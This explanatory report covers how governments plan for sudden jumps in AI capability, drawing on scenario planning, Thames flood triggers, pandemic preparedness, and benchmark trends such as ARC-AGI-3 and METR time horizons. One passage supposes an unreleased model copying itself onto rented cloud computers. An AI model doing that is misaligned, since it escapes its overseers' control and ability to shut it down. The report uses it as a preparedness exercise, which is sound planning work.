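# Planning for sudden jumps in AI capability: scenarios, expert panels and monitoring

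## What is a capability jump, and why plan for several futures?

A capability jump is a gain in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is large compared with the earlier trend, or that happens faster than institutions can respond. Governments and AI developers prepare for such jumps with methods largely from defence planning, business and flood control. They write down several plausible futures and agree in advance what to watch for and who will act.

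A recent case came in April 2026. The AI developer Anthropic had found in internal testing that its model Claude Mythos Preview could uncover hidden software flaws at a scale and speed beyond any existing tool or human effort. The company declined to release the model to the public and offered it to a small set of vetted companies for defensive work, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. On 7 April the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of large banks to make sure they knew of the danger and were protecting their systems, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The following week the model dominated talks among finance ministers and central bankers at the spring meetings of the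 International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Washington, though most policymakers had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, The Irish Times reported in *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

The definition uses two measures because a capability can grow at a steady rate and still outpace people's ability to respond. A capability that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold in two years, so a ministry that takes two years to write a rule will then face a system very different from the one it had in mind.

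### Breaks, accelerations and late sightings

People call something a "jump" when a trend breaks, when a trend speeds up, or when outsiders learn late about a gain because it happened inside a laboratory or because tests missed it. Measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, show some of each. AISI estimates time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyberattack tasks at an 80% success rate was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

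If H₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time, the horizon after t months is H₀ × 2^(t/d). A break multiplies the horizon once by a factor k and leaves d unchanged, so every later level arrives d × log₂k months earlier. For example, a fourfold break on a trend with a 4.7-month doubling time brings each later level forward by 9.4 months. An acceleration shortens d, so the time planners lose grows with the number of doublings needed to reach a level. If the doubling time falls from 8 months to 4.7, a level three doublings away arrives in about 14 months instead of 24. An institution can catch up after a break with one hurried effort, but an acceleration requires it to shorten its procedures permanently.

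AISI could not tell which of these it was looking at. Two models above a line are compatible with either, and the test had few tasks hard enough to measure further gains. Only six tasks took human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Progress has continued. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and that both newer models broke into on every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. But a result on one simulated network does not give a point on the time-horizon curve, so it does not settle the shape of the trend.

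Noticing an ability late is a different problem, because the ability itself may have grown quite smoothly. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before any bank regulator did, and the most capable models are often unreleased, as Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*. Testing can also hide a gain. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates rise so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before, although no new product had appeared in between. Access to unreleased models and more generous testing help with this problem, but faster rule-making would not.

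### Deep uncertainty and scenarios

An insurer who covers house fires deals in risk, because past fires yield usable probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model of how events will unfold. More data cannot resolve deep uncertainty, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for British policymakers. That is a little too strong for AI, since results from a few more models might well have shown AISI whether its trend had steepened, but such data tend to arrive after the decisions they would have informed.

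Forecasts vary widely on when artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. A large survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for a related milestone, while some leaders of AI companies expected arrival within one to four years. Differing definitions account for part of the gap, but people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, also reached very different conclusions.

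A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and later events show whether it was right. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, used to test plans rather than to predict. The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slackens and AI disrupts less than people expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It deliberately attached no likelihoods to them. Officials can test a policy by asking how it would fare in each scenario. A policy that works only in "Slow Burn" depends on progress slackening. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power still carry real predictive information, but they advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as dates to optimise around.

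### Warning and response on the Thames

London's flood defences show how planners connect a measurement to a decision. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river in the east of the city, closes against storm tides and unusually high tides. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes the method behind the long-term plan for the estuary. Planners track quantities or observations, called indicators, such as the sea level at Southend or the number of times the Barrier closes each year. Each indicator has a threshold at which the existing defences need an intervention. The threshold for closures is 70 a year, because closing more often makes the Barrier less reliable. The response is to raise the walls upriver so that the Barrier can stay open during higher tides and close less often. In AI, the corresponding threshold is a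 level of capability at which the risk is judged to change enough to need different safeguards.

Flood walls take years to plan and build. Lead time is the time between a warning and when the response is ready. To set a decision date, planners estimate when the indicator will reach the threshold and subtract the lead time. They then move the date earlier in case the water rises faster than their best estimate.

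A trigger expresses this date as a value of the quantity being monitored. When the quantity reaches that pre-set value, usually below the threshold, a named party must take a named action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closures rise by two a year and the walls need 15 years. The trigger is then the threshold of 70 minus 2 × 15, or 40 closures. For a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, the trigger is instead the threshold divided by 2^(L/d), where L is the lead time and d is the doubling time. With a lead time of one year, the trigger would be about a third of the threshold on AISI's 8-month trend and about a sixth on its 4.7-month trend, so a trigger just under the threshold would give almost no warning.

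Planners also watch for signposts, which are developments that show one scenario becoming more likely and call for a review of the plan. On the Thames, one signpost is the sea rising markedly faster than the plan assumed. After such a review, Ramsbottom and Reeder allow planners either to keep the chosen works and change the dates, or to switch to an alternative they have already prepared. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or for AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either development would undermine plans that assume a long wait.

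The Thames plan has changed in this way. The Barrier is expected to stop giving the required protection against storm tides in about 2070, and officials must choose among seven options for its future by 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency brought that deadline forward from 2050 to leave enough time for planning and approval, and brought the deadline for the upriver walls forward from 2065 to 2050. The required wall heights stay the same even if the dates move again.

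AI is harder to plan for than a river. The agency reviews its indicators every five years, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*, but five years at AISI's faster pace would contain almost thirteen doublings. AI labels are also easier to redefine than a count such as 70 closures a year. A US executive order of September 2026 defined "super intelligence" to mean everything the term "artificial intelligence" already covered, and Bello objects that the word can therefore no longer mark a point at which closer checks begin.

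### Predict-then-act and monitor-and-adapt

Most governments rank AI dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls this "predict-then-act" and contrasts it with "monitor-and-adapt". In the second approach, planners ask what a government must be able to do across many possible futures, and revisit the answer when agreed signposts appear.

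Officials rank risks by expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If experts put the yearly chance of an AI disaster anywhere between one in ten and one in a thousand, its expected harm varies a hundredfold. That may be enough to rank it first or nearly last, depending on whom officials asked. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public risk register, entirely leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks that its assessors consider rarer than once in 100,000 years.

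Monitor-and-adapt needs less agreement about probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would detect this today, which agency would be responsible and what legal power would let it order a shutdown, and they can find the gaps without settling how likely the event is. If-then commitments, in which a developer promises stated safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability, rest on a similar idea. The drawback is a list of preparations well beyond any realistic budget, so somebody still has to choose among them. That choice may depend on judgments about likelihood, if only in deciding which futures to include.

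### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain's experience before COVID-19 shows how predict-then-act can fail. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), from the public inquiry into the pandemic, gives the fullest account. From 2005 until the eve of COVID-19, official assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. Because there had been three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century, officials put the chance of another at 3% in any year. They also wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each group of risks. In 2019 the influenza scenario assumed 820,000 deaths, while the scenario for other emerging infectious diseases assumed 200, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003. The expert committee that advised on the second scenario had called such an outbreak likely but had declined to estimate its probability or impact any further.

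The ranking was defensible, and Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk. But officials wrongly assumed that influenza could stand for every pandemic, so they saw no need to prepare separately for another disease on that scale. The influenza scenario also assumed mass illness, which left little reason to plan for stopping the spread, and Britain had no system of testing and contact tracing that it could scale up. When a coronavirus arrived that people without symptoms could pass on, the government all but abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

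These officials did use scenarios, and their documents warned against reading them as predictions. But they had only one pandemic-scale scenario to plan against, so the warning had little effect. A 2010 review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had already raised this concern.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. Other witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight. Hallett rejects this because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Hammond's point about capacity is harder to dismiss, but planners can partly address it by using a few scenarios that differ in ways that change the response, such as how a disease spreads and whether early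 action can contain it. The case is good evidence of what a single scenario leaves out, but weaker evidence of what several would have achieved, because Hallett also blames overly complex institutions and a failure to learn from past exercises, and extra scenarios would not have fixed either problem.

### From nuclear strategy to deep uncertainty

Scenario planning has its origins in the late 1940s, according to the management magazine strategy+business. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, worked through how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, a subject with almost no past cases to calculate from. Pierre Wack, an economist at the French arm of the oil company Shell, knew of Kahn's approach and tried it on the energy business. As Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios*, the team first crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's restrictive oil regime,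 and got four futures that didn't help anyone make a decision. The team made progress by separating what was still uncertain from what earlier events had already settled. For example, once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach the cities downstream within days. In oil, Wack's team studied the interests of each producing country and concluded that Iran would turn from expanding output to raising prices.

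Shell began using scenarios experimentally in 1971 and recommended them across the group in 1973, the year of the oil crisis. Wack, who headed the planning team and so was not a neutral judge, credits them with preparing managers for such a crisis, though not for its timing. Harvard Business Review (2013) concluded that prediction was never really the purpose of the practice. Some practitioners complained that the method had shrunk to a workshop of three or four days, after which everyone went back to business as usual. The field of decision making under deep uncertainty, which took shape in the 2000s, links scenarios more closely to decisions. Its practitioners use methods such as robust decision making to look for plans that hold up across many futures, and they revisit those plans when signposts appear. Mengesha and colleagues trace the field's influence in US defence, financial supervision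 and Dutch flood control, and argue that nobody has yet applied it seriously to AI.

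## Do AI capabilities really jump?

Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether AI abilities ever arrive abruptly or only seem to because of how people score them. The answer matters to planners because they can extrapolate a smooth trend but not a true break.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As model size increases, test scores stay near random guessing until some critical size, then rise well above that level. Extrapolating from small models' results would not have predicted the rise. Common examples include multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks.

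Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps come from how the tests are scored. Many tests give credit only for answers that are right in every detail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the jumps became gradual, predictable curves under a smoother measure, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct token.

If an answer needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

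| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

At 0.50 per step, the model would get about one answer in a thousand right. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 lifts the final score by only 11 points, which a short test might miss. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.99 lifts the score by about another 80 points. Real models sometimes catch their own mistakes, and sometimes one error ruins every step after it, so the true figures will differ. The curve keeps this general shape as long as the answer needs every step.

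### Smooth underneath, sudden in use

Schaeffer's argument explains why a graph can jump when the model has improved steadily. But the jump still matters when only a complete result is useful, which is often the case. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in, for example, may gain nothing. The newer models that broke into AISI's simulated network may have been only modestly more reliable at each step than the model that failed.

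*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the point more generally. A model has a continuous score and passes a test when that score exceeds a threshold. The pass rate is the probability that this happens. If the scores cluster tightly, a small shift in their average moves most of them past the threshold. In an invented example where the pass mark is 70 and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, moving the average from 60 to 70 to 80 raises the pass rate from 2% to 50% to 98%.

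Users set thresholds of this kind too. A company might keep a human checker until an AI system gets 90% of jobs right. If each job has ten steps, the system needs about 99% accuracy per step. At that accuracy, it would complete a hundred-step job correctly only 37% of the time. To reach 90% on the longer job, it would need about 99.9% accuracy per step.

So an official who could measure accuracy per step would often see the change coming, but they would need to know which steps to measure. The steps in long multiplication are clear, but nobody can list the steps for finding a new kind of software flaw until somebody has found one.

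### Transitions that survive a change of metric

Later research partly supports both sides. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of AI models, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in a model's error on individual examples, and in its internal representations during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous measures even in small models, so a model does not have to be large to show them.

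An average score can also hide changes in performance. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, they at first did worse on the hard questions and better on the easy ones, so the overall score barely changed. Performance on the easy questions then fell for a while before improving steadily, and the overall score began to rise sharply when that fall ended. In their account, the rise is real, but it is unexpected if one tracks only the overall score. Wu and Lo used the separate curves to predict where it would begin.

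A claim of emergence is stronger if it survives the checks listed in *From Approximation to Emergence*. These are to use a continuous score where possible, compare questions of equal difficulty, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look for internal measures that change before the visible score does. Some supposedly emergent abilities turn out to combine memory, knowledge of language and the model's skill at working out a task from examples in the prompt. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

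This evidence is of limited use to governments because most of it concerns model size or the course of one training run, while officials see AI as a series of releases, months apart. At that interval, smooth progress looks like a series of steps. A sharp transition during training looks much the same from outside, because in both cases one release lacks the ability and the next has it. The record of releases is therefore more direct evidence of whether institutions face jumps.

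### ARC-AGI-3, March to November 2026

One of the steepest recent rises came on ARC-AGI-3, a test of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by acting. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026) kept only games that at least two of them solved completely at first sight. If a capable human needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² on that level, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%.

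Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that passes it information and controls what it can remember. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Most scores in the table below come from the foundation's paper, its September test report and ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard-harness figures for November come from two newsletters by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026).

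| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months, and most of that gain must come from better models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that the earlier models noticed, for example, that pressing a button rotated an object, but drew the wrong conclusions about how the game worked.

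The scoring still exaggerates the suddenness because players must finish each level to reach the next, and later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game played at human efficiency, with the same independent chance of solving each level, raising that chance from 20% to 50% to 90% raises the expected score from 2% to 12% to 69%. The squared penalty for wasted moves probably adds less to the exaggeration, because ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

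The harness accounts for much of the rest. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

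The standard harness is better for ranking models, but the higher score matters more for judging danger, because attackers and customers can choose their own settings. Finding the most a model can do is called capability elicitation, and it made a large difference here. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred set-up with its reasoning effort turned off, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The same article warned against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes two harnesses. On the standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks.

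Spending explains less, because on the standard harness Astra's best run was also its cheapest, at about $26,000 for 55 games. That is roughly $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt.

Targeted training is harder to rule out. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones, but a developer could still generate many lookalikes to train on. ARC Prize believes that leading models had absorbed a great deal of material from the two earlier ARC tests, whether or not their developers intended it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' colour code, which the prompt had not mentioned. This exposure makes it harder to interpret the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, a level that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats as noise, to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

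ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", though it declined to call the model AGI. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on a broad index, the same score as the model it replaced, according to The Next Web. Other developers' models lagged behind Astra, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still scored below 6% on ARC-AGI-3 in October.

### FrontierMath and paid freelance work

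FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last remaining problem that no AI system had solved. Because Epoch revised the problems, the scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible revision explains a gap of more than 90 points.

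Smaller differences in benchmark scores deserve more suspicion. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 first listed a FrontierMath score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, then 78%, then 83%. Developers also train models heavily on mathematics, where software can check many of the answers. This training makes models better at mathematics, but the gain may not carry over to work that is harder to check.

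The Remote Labor Index tests work of that sort by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra therefore failed about four freelance projects in five, although it had scored close to the maximum on the other two tests.

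The rise in scores on freelance work still looks like progress by the models. Targeted training probably explains less of it, because the projects have no simple answer key. Extra computing at high effort may explain some of Fable's lead. Nearly finished projects also count as failures, so another modest improvement in the models could raise the score a lot.

### Tests for a change in the overall trend

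Single benchmarks are a poor guide to the general pace of AI progress, partly because they stop distinguishing between the best models. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on a common scale, so analysts can track the most capable models after individual benchmarks stop being useful.

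Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined whether the index had followed one straight line or two between December 2021 and December 2025. Out of 149 models, the analysts took the 17 that set a new record and tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it.

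A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch used two statistical criteria that penalise extra complexity. Both favoured the bend, by about 13 to 1 and 6 to 1. When Epoch repeatedly resampled the data, 90% of the estimated speed-ups fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and the estimated dates ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore fairly good, but its date is uncertain. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would have no turning point.

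Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a broader test, fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: Epoch's index, time horizons and a mathematics index. The best description used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

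The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, had not accelerated. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for much. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that other work may not have sped up as much.

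Epoch AI updated the index in September 2026 and put the rates of progress at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line stood almost 5 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI capability therefore jumped and also began to rise faster. Since then the index has risen in a nearly straight line, at least until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the data. A broad average can easily hide a leap in one skill. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July but came in slightly below the index's trend line.

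A deeper objection to measuring acceleration this way is that the scale may be uneven. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine what a one-point gap means. If 15 points near the top of the scale represent less ability than 15 points lower down, some of the speed-up may come from the scale. Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, but it cannot create a sudden gap or a sharp corner, so either of these would be firmer evidence of a break. However, 17 record-setting models are too few to tell a corner from a curve with much confidence.

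### How often technologies break from trend

The research group AI Impacts looked for precedents in other technologies by searching 38 trends for events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, measured at the previous rate (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). To count as robust, an event also had to lie clearly outside any plausible extension of the earlier trend. Ten events met both criteria, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Five others were worth between ten and a hundred years of progress. A further 48 events departed from trend by at least ten years, but the records were too noisy or sparse for the departure to mean much.

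About 32% of the trends contained at least one of the large breaks. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that this overstates how common they are, because the researchers looked for suspected cases. In a given trend, a large break came about once in a thousand years. The result can also depend on the assumed earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was some 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing steadily or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were already following a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

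The Atlantic flight of 1919 is much like the ten-step answer. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but none could affect the record for crossing the ocean until it could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did, it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Observers could have seen the change coming by tracking aircraft, but not by watching only the Atlantic record.

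Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, showed a substantial break. The nine-month gain from reasoning models is tiny by the same criterion, a century of progress. That criterion suits historians, but nine months can matter a great deal to an agency that needs two years to write a rule. Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends had sharply changed speed at some point, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a break. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but the arrival of reasoning models fits it. Officials who see a break in an AI trend therefore have some reason to shorten their review schedule without waiting to learn whether the old rate will return.

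## Which measurements give advance notice?

A government that wants warning of a new AI ability can extend a trend across existing models, predict a model's results before its developer trains it, or look for traces of the ability in weaker models. It can also track the money and computing power developers are committing. Spending may give years of notice but does not show which skill will improve. Tests on a finished model identify the skill but often leave only weeks to respond.

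### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models. Like AISI, METR estimates time horizons, and its main figure uses a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest tasks, such as picking out one type of file from four names, took people a few seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. Human testers made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

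For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task of a given length: p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task.

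The hours in a time horizon measure task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% figure also combines tasks with very different success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

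Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They extended the trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### How much notice the trend gives

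The trend has since steepened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old suite. The estimates from 2024 onward were 89 days on the new suite and 109 on the old. The choice of tasks therefore explains part of the change, but growth was faster from 2024 onward on both suites.

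In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra used the trend to predict the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, though the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at no less than 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder.

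The intervals are so wide because METR was running out of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. People had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR estimated the other times. In a progress report the month after the enlarged suite came out, METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated. Small choices in the analysis matter more when a suite is close to saturation. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

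The notice a planner gets depends heavily on the estimates of the present horizon and its doubling time. The notice before a horizon reaches a level T is d × log₂(T/H₀), where H₀ is the present horizon and d the doubling time. If T is 167 hours and the count starts in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a horizon of 55 hours and an 89-day doubling time give 143 days, ending in late August 2026. A horizon of 8.5 hours and a 131-day doubling time give 563 days, ending in October 2027. Both dates come before the earliest one in the original forecast, but they are 14 months apart. An official could safely have concluded that the original forecast was too slow, but would not have known whether there was time to write a new rule.

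The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If METR picks tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the doubling time barely changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a 131-day doubling time, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. The analysis could not rule out one bias that would affect the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, it rated those tasks as too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

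The 50% horizon also gives notice of more dependable performance. With a 131-day doubling time and 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the first model to reach 80% success on tasks of a given length arrives about nine to eleven months after the first to reach 50%. A business that needs reliable work can use those months to prepare. The delay protects less against an attacker who can try again after a failure.

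### Longer tasks and real work

Harder tests won't necessarily make the trend easier to read. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises. A model's time horizon appears to jump across such a range when its ability has changed only a little.

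The existing tasks stop at 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty rises evenly beyond that. If the horizon went from 40 hours to 400, officials would need to know how hard models found the individual tasks before calling it a leap. But when the two statisticians estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours, the rescaled results almost matched METR's curve. That suggests the curve follows ability quite well even where the hours are doubtful.

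METR has begun to replace the old suite. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success depended on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

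Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes using AI models' performance to predict how long people would need, so that each new benchmark would not require its own human study. This method is useful for filling gaps between tasks that people have already done. It is riskier for tasks that take several weeks, because it relies on a stable link between human time and AI performance, and Nguyen and Fithian doubt that the link will hold for tasks that long.

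Models' time horizons can be much shorter on real jobs than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used Epoch AI's capability index to estimate recent models' METR horizons at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's data. If horizons double every 131 days, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or nearly two years of notice.

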